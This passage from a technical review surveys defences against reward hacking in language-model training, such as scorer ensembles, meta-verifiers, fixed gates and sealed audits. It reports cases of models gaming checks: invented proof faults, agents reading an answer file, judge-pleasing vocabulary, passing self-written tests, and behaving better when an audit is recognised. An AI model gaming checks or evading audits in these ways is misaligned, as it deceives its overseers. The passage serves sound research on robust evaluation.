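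All three rules fail if the third scorer also accepts the trick. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for averaged scores. If the scorers' errors are independent, the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable value shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of scorers, so using four times as many scorers roughly halves the gap. If the scorers share a bias, the policy instead approaches the policy that is best according to the biased average.

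Scorers fine-tuned from the same base model are likely to share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reviews research in which ensembles whose members were pretrained separately were more robust to optimisation than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But even scorers that seem different may make the same errors on the outputs that optimisation produces. A developer can test for this by counting how many outputs from a run that exploited one scorer are accepted by the others.

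### Retraining the check

An ensemble of fixed checks still has to score outputs that change during training. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more errors as the model writing the solutions improved, while a verifier updated alongside that model made fewer.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Its verifier lists the faults in a proof and then scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier's training reward depended only on how close this score was to an expert's, so the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing faults that weren't there.

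To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model, a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of such analyses. It judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and its rating multiplies the verifier's reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, so some of the rise may come from analyses that exploit its errors.

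The verifier's score then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, it produced proofs whose faults the verifier sometimes missed, and Shao and colleagues used these proofs to retrain the verifier. To label a proof, they had the verifier analyse it many times and the meta-verifier examine every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof counted as correct. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in quality checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

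The proof writer also had to assess its own work. The proof's score made up 76% of its reward, and the quality of its self-assessment made up 24%. A worthless proof could therefore earn 0.24 if the model accurately described it as worthless, but earned nothing if the model called it perfect.

Mathematical experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. This is good evidence that training against a learned verifier can produce sound proofs. The results don't show how much retraining the verifier helped, because Shao and colleagues did not compare their system with one trained against a frozen verifier. The labelling procedure also has a weakness: if both the verifier and the meta-verifier miss a fault, the proof is labelled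 correct and the next verifier learns to accept similar proofs.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later verifier whose training reward depends on how well its analysis agrees with experts' findings. The verifier examines each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight passes do. As with majority votes, extra passes help little against a fault that each pass nearly always misses. This rule also rejects some correct proofs. If each pass independently has a 95% chance of accepting a correct proof, the chance that all eight accept it is only 66%.

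Updating the check and the policy together can create new failures. *V1* (2026) describes training one model both to write programs and to compare them. With a simpler reward, the model learned to give every program a middling score, which was never very wrong, so the final method rewarded a score only if it came within 0.2 of the truth. Practising on pairs of wrong programs could also lead the model to write empty ones, which are easy to recognise as wrong, so the method used only pairs with at least one correct program. It raised accuracy on three programming benchmarks by 2.7 to 8.7 points over training on writing alone. Both of its rewards relied on trusted tests, so the result doesn't show that a model can safely retrain a check on its own verdicts.

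### Gates that a judge can't overrule

Fixed rules can catch some simple errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that improves the prompts of AI agents that review contracts and code. One language model proposes an edit to a prompt and another judges it. Before the judge sees the edit, a program counts the new examples and changed instructions, searches for text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and checks that the prompt still asks for output in the agreed format. An edit that breaks a rule fails regardless of the judge's verdict. When an edit passes both the rules and the judge, the system reruns the training cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

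An early failure shows why format rules are useful. While revising the prompt for a judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's responses no longer contained any ratings, so the program filled in a default of 3 out of 5 each time. The defaults happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's ratings were, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the program selected the broken prompt.

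Over about 50 rounds, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that the judge had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases, rather than applying the rules about the text, caught these six. Two more edits added too many examples, which Wahi attributes to inconsistent instructions, as the optimiser's guidelines allowed three examples and the program only one. The log also includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes that only a human audit caught it. The remaining four entries are three edits that told the agent to use files or commands, and one failure on a canary, a test case that no honest agent can pass.

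One of 47 contract cases mistakenly required the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation. Agents that had found a file with the answers passed all 47 cases, including this one. Without access to files, the same agent passed 68.1%. Wahi now deliberately adds such cases as canaries, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Fixed rules catch only the violations their author anticipated. One optimiser made a validly formatted edit that filled the agent's explanations with the judge's preferred vocabulary. The edit raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent any better at finding defects. The optimiser can also learn from rejections, since it receives the reasons and may try up to three times. Even an exact gate can be too easy to satisfy, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists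 weak or vacuous specifications as a way to pass formal verification. Wahi did not run the system without its gates, so we can't tell from the log how much they improved the final prompts.

### Sealed audits

A sealed audit is a test set whose contents the policy never sees. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write game-playing programs along with tests for them. After ten rounds on the Atari game Breakout, GPT-5.5's final program passed all the tests GPT-5.5 had written but scored 7.4 points, compared with a human reference of 30.5.

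The researchers then added a hidden set of games and rejected any program that did clearly worse on them than the current one. The model learned only whether each program was accepted. In a third version, it also saw the hidden scores. The table shows average final scores over three runs:

| Model | No audit | Sealed audit | Audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
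| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The sealed audit helped every model. Keeping the scores secret also seems to have helped, but the runs varied too much to be sure of the size of the effect. The rule permits a small decline with each accepted change, and these declines can add up. With a tolerance of 5%, ten accepted changes could lower the audit score by about 40%.

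An audit can also supply the reward itself. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, reward a model for each drop in its prediction error on a sealed set and penalise it for each rise. If the error goes from 2.0 to 1.5, back up to 1.8 and down to 1.4, the rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, which add up to the total improvement of 0.6. Without the penalty, the model would get 0.9, and it could get more by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing.

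A finite audit only estimates the true error. Let Δ be the largest gap between the audit error and the true error for any model that training could reach. Then the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however many training steps there are, because only the gaps for the first and last models contribute, and each is at most Δ. This guarantee is weak if the model can memorise the audit, because Δ is then large.

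To test this limit, Mittal and Gupta simulated an attacker that could request its score on a 200-item audit 8,000 times but never saw the items. It overfitted the audit in all 20 runs. Its apparent progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24 on average, well above their threshold of 1.64. Scoring each request on a fresh random subset reduced the excess to 1.37. Rounding the scores, publishing only clear improvements or releasing a single score reduced it to zero. A larger audit also helped, and the attack failed in every run with at least 3,200 items. The experiments used small models that predict grid puzzles, not written reasoning.

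### How yes-or-no decisions leak an audit

Hiding the scores doesn't fully seal an audit, because every decision to accept or reject a version reveals something about the hidden questions. Suppose a sealed audit has 100 yes-or-no questions and the model can only guess the answers, so it starts with about 50 right. Each new version changes one randomly chosen answer, and the developer keeps it only if the audit score rises. After 200 decisions, the model will have about 93 right on average, though it will still get only half of any new questions right.

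Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, account for this leak by counting the possible sequences of decisions. If the developer tests one new version per round and accepts three in the first 99 rounds, there are 156,849 possible sequences. The version tested in round 100 depends on the audit only through this sequence, so an ordinary significance test is valid for any one sequence. Their method, REUSE, divides the permitted error rate among all possible sequences and accepts a version only if it passes the resulting stricter test.

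The drawback is that later improvements have to be larger to be detected. Suppose an audit uses 2,000 problems, the total error rate is 5%, and two versions get different results on 20% of problems. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect is about 3.2 percentage points in the first round and 7.5 points in round 100 after three acceptances.

In an experiment with REUSE, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies types of forest cover. With an audit of 2,000 examples, always keeping the change that gained most on the audit led to about 390 acceptances over 30 runs. Of these, 75 were false, meaning that the change did not improve results on separate data. REUSE made no false acceptances, and its true improvement was about the same (7.02 points against 7.04). A simpler correction for the number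 of tests, which ignores the leak, also made no false acceptances but improved the program by only 2.35 points.

Even without any correction, the leak made the audit overstate the final improvement by only 0.43 points, so most of the measured progress was real. The guarantee matters more when a policy can adapt more closely to the audit, but it holds only if the audit reveals nothing except its decisions. It no longer holds if a developer reads the failed cases and adjusts the training data accordingly.

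A model may also recognise an audit and behave better during it. Suppose it fails 10% of ordinary cases, recognises half of the audit cases and makes 80% fewer errors on those. The audit will then show a failure rate of only 6%. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes drawing the audit at random from the cases the model handles in real use, so that nothing distinguishes the audited cases from the rest. The auditor fixes the selection in advance, publishes an encrypted commitment to it, and reveals it only afterwards.

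### Matching the measure to the error

| Measure | Error it addresses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Using a learned check only to select finished solutions | Training makes a rare false positive common | The search is large enough to find the false positive anyway |
| Multiplying by an exact verifier | Wrong answers earn high learned scores | No exact verifier exists, or wrong answers earn a little and the algorithm rescales it |
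| Using the check as a baseline | The policy earns reward for raising the check's score | Unknown, because Yeung and Ramaswamy did not test it |
| Auditing groups with few passes | A false positive is the main source of reward on a hard problem | The stronger verifier accepts the same trick |
| Ensemble of checks | Scorers make different mistakes | The scorers share a mistake |
| Retraining the check | Error rates change as the policy's outputs change | The new labels repeat the old mistakes |
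| Meta-verifier | The verifier gives the right score for invented reasons | Both models miss the same fault |
| Fixed gate | A judge excuses a known violation | No rule covers the violation |
| Sealed audit | The policy adapts to the checks it can see | Scores or decisions leak, or the policy recognises the audit |
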